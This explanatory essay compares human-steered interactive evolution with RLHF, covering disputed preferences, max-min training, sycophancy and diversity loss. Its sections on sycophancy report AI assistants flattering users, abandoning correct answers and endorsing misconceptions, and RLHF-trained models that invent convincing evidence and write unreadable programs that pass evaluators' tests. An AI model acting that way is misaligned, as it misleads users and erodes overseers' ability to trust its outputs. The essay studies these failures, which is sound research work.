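P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The test dataset mixed ratings from people who had judged helpfulness with ratings from people who had judged harmlessness, and the model was not given labels to separate them. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the model had detected the conflict. A second version spread probability over fixed score levels. Ranking answers by a pessimistic estimate from the bottom of the range reduced how often this version ranked a harmful answer above a safe one,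 from 32% of test cases to 13%.

That conflict came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a similar model on ordinary disagreements between raters, and it identified the disputed pairs clearly better than standard reward models did. A developer who knows that a pair is disputed still has to decide what the policy should do about it.

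Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose an answer, which is to serve whichever group is worst off. Their method goes like this:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts their choices.
2. Retrain each model on its own raters, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Find the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest score.
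4. Train the policy towards that group's preferences, with the usual KL penalty, then go back to step 3.

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a single reward model's minimum error for a group rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. In their tests, a single model trained on two groups of equal size predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the first and 42% for the second, which is worse than random guessing.

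On the same pair of groups, a policy trained with the ten-to-one reward model beat the original language model 55% of the time by the majority's standards but 45% by the minority's. The max-min policy won 58% and 60% of the time, respectively. GPT-4 simulated the raters and also judged the results, on 50 prompts, so the method still needs testing on people.

A more basic difficulty with max-min is that the zero point of each group's scores is arbitrary, so shifting one group's scores can change which group looks worst off. Developers have to decide how to make the groups' scores comparable.

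In an earlier experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, so a short positive review satisfies both. The 60/40 example is harder if no answer can be both A and B. The table gives the chance that a person receives the answer they prefer, assuming both groups value their preferred answer equally.

| Approach | People who prefer A | People who prefer B | Everyone |
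|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, b = 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| One policy that matches the 60/40 split | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| One policy trained by max-min | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A separate policy for each group | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a single policy, treating the minority better means disappointing more people overall. Separate policies avoid this trade-off if developers can learn what each group or person wants.

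Reward models still have difficulty judging answers for individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they meet one user's needs, and leading reward models struggle to pick the one that suits the user better. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to judge personalized answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. The raters were judging on behalf of somebody else and agreed only moderately, so ratings from the users themselves might have given the models a better signal. But one person's ratings can also change over time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one community member rated the same images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, partly because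 the rater had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that many public datasets have only one rater per answer, which makes it impossible to estimate disagreement. To fill this gap, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released a dataset called Community Alignment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

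Their experiments suggest that extra raters won't help if the answers are too alike. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found a wide spread of values in every country, while the answers 21 language models gave in English were almost all at the secular and self-expressive end. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking it to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

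Zhang, Milli and colleagues then trained models towards particular values. Fine-tuning on independently written answers barely changed the models' behaviour, but models trained on the deliberately varied answers beat the originals about 70–90% of the time. An AI judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so this part of the study measures what models can learn from the data, not how satisfied people would be. Breeding is also limited by the variety of the options, because a user who wants a car can't pick one from a screen of faces.

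### When a crowd votes on the next generation

The first shared breeding systems put everyone's choices into one population. At two museum exhibits that Karl Sims built in the 1990s, visitors bred pictures or virtual creatures by selecting from a row of displays, and each visitor continued where the last had stopped. Electric Sheep, a screen saver by the artist Scott Draves, showed fractal animations on many people's computers and let them vote for the ones they liked. In 2006, Szumlanski and colleagues combined users' votes into a fitness function and used an ordinary genetic algorithm to evolve characters for an interactive story. This spared users fatigue, but it combined all their opinions into a single target.

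The Living Image Project shows how slow voting can be. Visitors to its website could each cast up to 25 votes a day on one shared population of pictures, and the site bred a new generation after every 300 votes. In 14 months, 8,346 votes produced 25 generations, only slightly more than the average Picbreeder user completed in one session.

Secretan and colleagues blame pooling for mediocre results in such systems, arguing that users' choices conflict and that an average of them may please nobody. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by running the same system with and without pooling, and Living Image might have disappointed because it ran for so few generations. DarwinTunes also pooled its listeners' ratings, and other listeners still found that its loops improved for about 600 generations. Pooling may do little harm while people's tastes agree, as they perhaps do when most candidates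 are unpleasant noise.

Lehman and Miikkulainen provide more direct evidence in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to breed pictures with the same kind of encoding as Picbreeder. Each worker earned 5 cents for rating nine pictures on a scale of 1 to 5. Five workers judged each generation and a run lasted ten generations, so the selection for one run cost $2.50.

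Lehman and Miikkulainen gave each picture offspring according to how many workers had made it their favourite. In preliminary tests, breeding from the pictures with the highest average ratings had worked less well, because many of the interesting pictures were divisive. If two workers rate a picture 5 and three rate it 1, it averages 2.6 and loses to a picture that everybody rates 3. When favourites are counted, the first picture has two supporters and the second may have none. The paper gives no figures for the preliminary tests, but the arithmetic applies equally to a reward model trained on average ratings.

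With the new rule, paid selection worked. When the researchers started with pictures that a program had already evolved to be unusual, a separate group of workers rated the final favourites significantly higher than the starting pictures. Workers also improved the layout of four fixed images, a task the researchers chose because it was dull.

### Volunteers and paid raters

Lehman and Miikkulainen's paid workers were in much the same position as RLHF annotators. Of the 620 in the picture experiments, 419 did only one task, so they never saw the results of their choices. Picbreeder users, by contrast, pick what they personally want and see the results on the next screen. The study did not compare the workers with volunteers, so it shows that strangers can be paid to select, but not that they select as well as volunteers do.

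Developers who pay people to judge can also tell them how to judge. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models perform much better when their training data follows clear annotation rules. People who relabelled a set of answers without AI tools matched the original human labels 76–81% of the time, depending on the measure. A language model with human guidance and retrieved examples matched them 84–93% of the time. Higher agreement makes the data easier to learn from, but some of that agreement may reflect the views of whoever wrote the rules. Dataset makers can also raise agreement by deleting samples that people disagreed on. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to put them back to study them.

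Volunteers are no more representative. One enthusiast published about a third of Picbreeder's pictures, and people who found the site boring left. Zhang, Milli and colleagues could balance part of their dataset by age, gender and ethnicity because they paid annotators $28–90 an hour. A panel like theirs is better suited to judging an assistant that everybody will use. People who care where a particular lineage goes may be more useful for exploring, even if few others care.

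### Does branching remove the conflict?

Secretan and colleagues write that with branching, "conflict over evolving a single image is eliminated". Taken literally, this is right, because two users with different plans for a picture each breed their own copy. Neither has to outvote the other, and nobody has to compare how strongly they want different things.

However, users still compete for attention, and Picbreeder brought back pooled votes to direct it. Its front page listed the top-rated pictures, the most-branched ones, and new ones with an average rating of at least 3. It also ranked users by how many of their recent pictures had become top-rated. A picture that a few people love and others dislike can fall short on average rating, as in Lehman and Miikkulainen's preliminary tests. This display may partly explain why more users branched from top-rated pictures.

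The designers knew about the risk and added search, tags and a panel of eight random pictures that changed with every visit. Users could therefore still find an unpopular picture, and only one of them had to be interested enough to breed from it. The same picture would have had no descendants in a system that breeds only from the winners of a vote.

Branching also requires results that can coexist. Two pictures on a website don't interfere with each other, and much of the disagreement in RLHF is similar. One user can have long answers and another short ones, so developers have little reason to average their preferences. Disputes over length, formatting and taste are common enough in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that separate settings or models could resolve a good share of the disagreements. But 16% of the disputes in MultiPref involved refusing a request on safety grounds, such as one for acceptable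 ways to physically discipline a pet. If each user could choose a model that answers, the refusal would protect nobody. People have to share one policy for rules like this, so some won't get the policy they prefer.

A personalized assistant can also hide the fact that others disagree. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model may express many views across its users while giving each user only the view they already hold. Picbreeder's users could see in the archive what other people had made from the same picture, but someone talking to a personalized assistant normally sees only the answers it gives them.

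## Can a human-steered search become sycophantic?

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or their interests. AI assistants do it, and researchers have traced part of this behavior to the human judgments behind RLHF. If people tend to reward agreement, removing the reward model won't solve the problem, because a person who makes every selection could still steer the search toward sycophantic results. This can only happen if the search produces something that can agree with a person, such as an essay rather than a picture of a butterfly.

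### Early evidence from AI assistants

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, an assistant answered a question and the researchers replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly conceded a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure, which cut accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user said they liked it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, even though they could name the real author when asked.

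Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model used the results to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

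For a more direct test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who held one of them. One reply agreed convincingly, while the other corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used for Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgments, scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Across all 266, it scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 drafts.

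Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made an assistant less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Reinforcement learning, however, made the assistant more likely to repeat mistakes about poets and to give biased feedback. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

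### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This early assessment covers several simultaneous changes, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed.

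OpenAI's decision to launch the update is just as relevant to human selection. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the users' response. People made this choice, not a reward model, and the approval of users who had tried the update helped the flattering version survive.

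### How strongly do people reward agreement?

Published measurements of sycophancy are hard to compare. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that one benchmark ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of a set of models, while another ranked it the least. The first mainly counts agreement about facts, and the second measures social behaviour such as taking the user's side. Some measures may also count good manners as sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote people's replies to sound more receptive without changing their conclusions, and the rewritten replies scored as more sycophantic.

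Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) dealt with part of this problem by first judging whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied an AI grader to three sets of human comparisons and recorded how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
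|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People slightly favoured agreement, often when the user was right. The datasets differed most when agreeing was a mistake. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while participants in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, chose it 2.3 points less often. So the preference for agreement depends on who is judging and what they think they are judging.

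Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such a preference into more sycophancy. For a prompt in which the user is mistaken, let A be 1 if an answer endorses the mistake and 0 if it doesn't. With the reward r, KL penalty weight b and normalizing number Z from the earlier formula, the best policy satisfies:

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(r/b)) / Z

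The covariance, taken over the starting policy's answers, is positive if agreement tends to go with a high reward and negative if correction does. Suppose the starting policy agrees with the mistaken user 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points more than every correcting one. At b = 0.1, training raises agreement to 97%. If correcting answers score 0.5 points more instead, the same training cuts agreement to 0.2%. The result also depends on how often the starting policy agrees. If it agreed only once in a million tries, the reward that favors agreement would raise the rate to 0.015%.

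To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took prompts containing a user's mistake and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. When a reward model picked the best of N ordinary answers, a larger N made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the other 60–70%.

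This experiment tested the second half of the explanation, how reward affects behaviour. The first half, how human bias affects reward, is a mathematical result that assumes unlimited comparisons. It fits Sharma and colleagues' data, but the reward models' preference for agreement could also have other sources, such as the AI judgments that some of them learn from.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that AI judgments can introduce a bias towards sycophancy. They asked an AI model to write grading rules for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy, but some of the rules rewarded agreement. The rule for social harmony favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model to follow the rule and another to follow its opposite. On average, the models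 trained to follow the rules endorsed unwarranted claims 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to follow the opposites. The researchers had selected these values because they seemed likely to produce the effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed results. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may therefore still get a sycophantic model.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

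People can also reward a wrong answer they didn't already believe, if it is convincing enough. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Its reward came from either a reward model made for the task or a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In the other, the model wrote a program and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people check programs in a similar way.

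Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

| Setting | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
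| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 for the story questions with the general reward. After training, the model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs had also become harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

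A later check casts doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to a few hundred. Based on a GPT-4o assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. In most examples, then, neither the policy nor the reward model had the information to identify the right answer, so the policy could raise its reward only by sounding more persuasive.

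Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They studied only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the programs' length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

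Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Their experiment still shows what can happen when whoever gives the reward can't check the answer. *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 paper, gives separate evidence that approval and honesty can diverge. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got an evaluator's top rating, but its use of weasel words rose by about 9.8% on a test of political neutrality.

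### What sycophancy needs

An assistant that learns to tell each user what they want to hear has to meet three conditions:

1. Its output can depend on information about the person it is trying to please.
2. The people judging it reward agreement or flattery, at least in some cases where they shouldn't.
3. Selection carries the habit over to new cases.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the first condition on 14 language models. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement, each from a fictional person with a detailed history. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person before the message raised unwarranted agreement in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models must have been responding to the match between the profile and the message. Because the people were fictional,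 these figures don't show how often real users get such answers.

The evidence for the second condition is the weak and uneven preference found in the human comparisons. For the third condition, Shapira and colleagues showed that selecting with a reward model increases agreement wherever the reward favours it. Wen and colleagues' result doesn't depend on the first condition, because an argument can mislead people without being tailored to any of them.

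### Pictures, arguments and research ideas

A Picbreeder image fails the first condition because its network has no input for the viewer, so everyone sees the same picture. Users' clicks do reflect their taste, and over many generations they can pull a lineage towards images with immediate appeal. But an image makes no claim about the world, so it can't endorse a false belief. This follows from how the program works and doesn't need an experiment.

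The same procedure could become sycophantic if people used it to breed arguments. A written argument has no access to its reader's beliefs, but the reader's clicks can gradually change what the arguments claim. Shapira and colleagues' proof for picking the best of N answers holds for any score, including how much a person likes an answer. If a user picks their favorite argument from each screen and tends to like arguments on their own side, those arguments will produce more than their share of offspring.

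A rough calculation shows how a weak preference could add up. Suppose that 10% of a large population of arguments endorse a mistaken view held by the user. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer 1.43 times as often as the less agreeable one. If arguments endorsing the view had 1.43 times as many offspring as the others, and offspring always kept their parent's position, their share would rise from 10% to 79% in ten generations. With Community Alignment's ratio of 1.10, it would reach only 23%. Neither result is a forecast, because the ratios include cases where agreement was warranted, and more agreeable answers may have won for other reasons.

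An evolved essay would still not be fully sycophantic, because someone with the opposite view who branched from it would inherit the first user's opinion. The third condition holds more fully if people evolve something that responds to its user, such as the standing instructions for a chatbot. Instructions that made the chatbot agree with the person selecting them could make it agree with everyone else too.

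Direct selection may produce more sycophancy than RLHF. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since people may favour answers that match their own misconceptions. In interactive evolution, the person whose ideas shape the search normally also judges the results. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, judged replies to somebody else's misconception. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and the large gap on invalid moral claims is consistent with the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

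Research ideas carry a further risk because a person choosing among 15 proposals can judge whether each sounds promising but often can't tell whether it would work. Finding out may take months. This resembles the faulty version of Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which the reward model was given the argument but not the story. A person who can't tell whether an idea is right can still favour ideas that sound right. This is an inference from question answering to research, and it would be weaker for ideas that users can test between generations.

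Watching every generation protects less against sycophancy than against reward-model overoptimization. A user can go back when a picture gets uglier, but an argument that flatters them may seem to be getting better. In RLHF, developers can subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from making agreement more common when the user is wrong. Using it is difficult because it requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know that the user is wrong. This option isn't available when a person steers the search by clicking on the argument they like best, because there is no reward to adjust.

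### Variants written by a language model

Some pick-a-variant systems use a language model to write the candidates. If the model has learned from human preferences, it may be sycophantic before the user clicks on anything. The 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested endorsed unwarranted claims in 0.2% to 48% of their answers even without a user profile, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

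A screen of 15 variants may not solve this, even though the user needs only one that disagrees with them. The variants come from one model responding to one request, and a model that agrees once may well agree every time. Similarly, independently written answers in the Community Alignment experiments often expressed the same values. If each variant instead had an independent 48% chance of endorsing the mistake, all 15 would do so only about once in 60,000 screens.

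Later generations could become more sycophantic if the program tells the model what the user has chosen so far. A list of past choices resembles the profiles and conversations that Bhattacharjee and colleagues added to their prompts. Without a profile, long conversations containing personal details raised unwarranted agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversations came from a different person. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, as an interpretation of its results, that each further turn gives a model another chance to move towards what the user seems to want. The experiments used ordinary messages, so expecting a similar effect from a history of clicks is also an inference.

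Developers could limit the effect by giving the model the selected text without the user's opinions or earlier choices. Rewording the request may also help. In experiments described in *SWAY* (2026), models were much more sycophantic towards statements than questions, and first-person wording made this worse. A program could therefore ask for variants on "whether cities should ban cars" without mentioning that the user thinks they should. However, the model would then have less information about what the user wants, and developers often show it the user's choices to provide that information.

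### When pleasing the user is the point

An artist could object that none of this is a fault. Someone who breeds pictures for their own wall wants pictures they like, and a program that supplies them has done its job. The user's taste is the only standard, so their favourite can't be the wrong answer. On this view, people call selection sycophantic when it has succeeded but they disapprove of the result.

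The objection is right for a picture that only has to please its owner, although the owner may later tire of it. But a witness could use the same procedure to breed a portrait of a suspect, by repeatedly choosing the closest of 15 faces. That portrait succeeds if it looks like the suspect, and a witness who drifts towards the face they expected a criminal to have will be satisfied with a picture of the wrong person. Likewise, a user who breeds a shoe design may love the look of a shoe that nobody can walk in.

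Arguments and advice are more often of this second kind, because people use them to decide what to do. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reviews experiments in which sycophantic AI made users more confident in their own position and less willing to repair relationships. In another experiment it reviews, sycophantic AI made it harder for people to correct misconceptions during a technical task. Those users may have liked the answers, as ChatGPT's test users apparently did in April 2025. Judging whether the answers were good required checking them against something other than the users' approval.

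## Which method keeps more variety, and why?

Interactive evolution looks far more varied than RLHF when everything its users have stored is counted, but a single breeding session can be as narrow as a single trained policy. Variety within one run means the differences among the pictures on a user's screen, or among the answers one policy gives to the same prompt. Variety across runs means the differences between separate sessions or separately trained models. Variety across an archive covers everything kept from all the runs, including results nobody is working on any more.

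### What RLHF does to one model's answers

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. RLHF did better on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input, and generalized much better on the hardest test, which used instructions with several steps.

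In a test of variety, 7-billion-parameter models wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 texts. After RLHF, the summaries of any one text were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

Kirk and colleagues also took one summary of each text and compared these with one another. The RLHF model's summaries were again less varied, but the gap was much smaller. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 drafts kept this kind of variety as high as before, or raised it, on the measures of wording and meaning. The reward model alone therefore can't explain the loss across texts, and the way reinforcement learning used it must also have mattered.

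When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, the summaries got worse and also less varied. A stronger penalty should have preserved more variety, since it holds the policy closer to its more varied starting point. Training evidently doesn't always reach the best policy that the formula describes.

These results cover only summaries. In early experiments on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

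### A taste for the familiar

A policy can become narrow even if raters think several answers are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this loss of variety to typicality bias, raters' tendency to favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their evidence that raters tend to prefer the answer to which a base model (one that hasn't been fine-tuned) assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct.

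The bias can be modelled as a bonus that grows with an answer's probability under the starting policy:

r(y) = quality of y + a × log(starting probability of y)

Here a is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength b gives:

new probability of y = (starting probability of y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(quality of y / b) / Z

If a is zero and all the answers are equally good, training changes nothing. If a is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely.

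Suppose a model compares time to a river 50% of the time, to a thief 30% and to a weaver 20%, and that all three metaphors are equally good. With a = 0.2, raters would choose the river over the thief about 53% of the time, which is hardly a preference at all. Training then produces these shares:

| | River | Thief | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After training, b = 1 | 53% | 29% | 18% |
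| After training, b = 0.1 | 78% | 17% | 5% |

The raters are the same in both trained cases, so most of the narrowing comes from how hard the developers optimize, as in the earlier example of a 60/40 split. Unlike in that example, the narrowing can happen here even if no rater dislikes the minority answer. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't reduce it, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their preference for familiar text.

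### Imitation can narrow a model first

Typicality bias can explain only the variety lost during preference training, and some models lose most of their variety earlier. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this loss in Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers published the model after every training stage. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

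Two versions went through the same three stages, with different data. The "Think" version first learned to imitate reasoning written by two other AI models. The "Instruct" version started from the imitation-trained Think model and learned from a broader set of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) and then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check. The table shows the change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

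| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Six other models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without imitation or DPO, and kept 93% of their variety on average. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety. Much of the loss can happen earlier, during imitation, before anyone compares two answers.

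Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data, because the version with two teachers lost more variety at the imitation stage than the version with many sources. That seems likely, but Instruct began from a model that had already lost variety, so the two versions aren't independent. The DPO data also included pairs judged by AI models, so the DPO column doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that imitation can also leave a model with more variety than its target, depending on the model and the dataset, so narrow examples may reduce variety more than imitation itself does.

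Some of the lost variety was worth losing, because a base model that gives five different wrong answers to a sum is more varied than a model that always gets it right. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. They also cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, which found that preference-trained models keep more variety than others among their high-quality outputs.

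A loss of variety is harder to excuse in stories, because a story prompt has no single correct answer. The base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 different ones, on a scale from 1 (all identical) to 16 (all unrelated). After full training, they amounted to about 2.6. The wording of Think's stories became more varied over the same training, so measuring vocabulary alone would have missed this loss. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models that had gone straight to reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety on this task, but they won only about half of their comparisons, so they had not become better at writing stories.

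### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* suggests that using several models recovers less variety than one might hope. It would recover more if each model narrowed towards a different style. The researchers put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

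In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing what counts as high. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above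 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the answers converge more than a shared subject explains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers implied.

Schaeffer and colleagues used an AI model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, and in about 80% of 750 answers from 15 newer ones, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither paper has a set of human answers to compare, so we can't tell from these data whether the models' answers are less varied than those of the people whose writing they might replace. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

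The cause is also unsettled. *Artificial Hivemind* mentions shared data and contamination with machine-written text as possible causes but leaves the question to later work. Olmo 3 points to another possible cause, which is that models trained to imitate the same few teachers could resemble one another before any human preferences are used.

### Variety that a prompt can recover

A model may also be able to produce more variety than it shows by default. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking it for several answers, each with a probability, instead of a single answer. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse. That fits the Community Alignment experiments, in which four answers written together covered a wider range of values than four written separately.

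Rewording a request has a smaller effect. In one rewording, Schaeffer and colleagues told models to play a poet known for startling imagery. Under their strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers a labeller could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and this increase was not statistically significant.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the loss of variety through prompting alone. They tested this by stopping the Think models from reasoning before answering, which restored no variety and made many answers worse. This rules out one remedy, but it gives little evidence about whether asking for several answers together would help.

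### A breeding session narrows too

When a Picbreeder user picks one parent, all 15 pictures on the next screen are its offspring. The only variety kept from the previous screen is what the chosen picture's network contains, and the new pictures differ only by what one round of mutation can change. This narrowing happens at the first pick, whatever the user's taste.

A rough calculation shows that pictures from separate sessions can differ much more than pictures on one screen. Suppose each mutation changes every gene by an independent random amount, and users pick at random. Two pictures on the same screen are each one round of mutation away from their common parent. Two pictures from the ends of separate 20-generation sessions that began with the same parent are each 20 rounds away from it. Their average squared genetic difference is therefore 20 times as large, although the last screen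 of each session is no more varied than the first. Sessions would differ more if users had different goals, and less if they all wanted faces.

Typicality bias could also pull a bred population toward the familiar, because selection accumulates over generations. Suppose each of the three metaphors above leaves offspring in proportion to exp(r), with equal quality and a = 0.2. If offspring were exact copies and the population were large, ten rounds would raise the river's share to 78%, just as training at b = 0.1 did. Mutation and people changing their minds would weaken the effect, but a small shared preference for the familiar could still reduce variety when people choose directly.

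### EvoEco and the added picture

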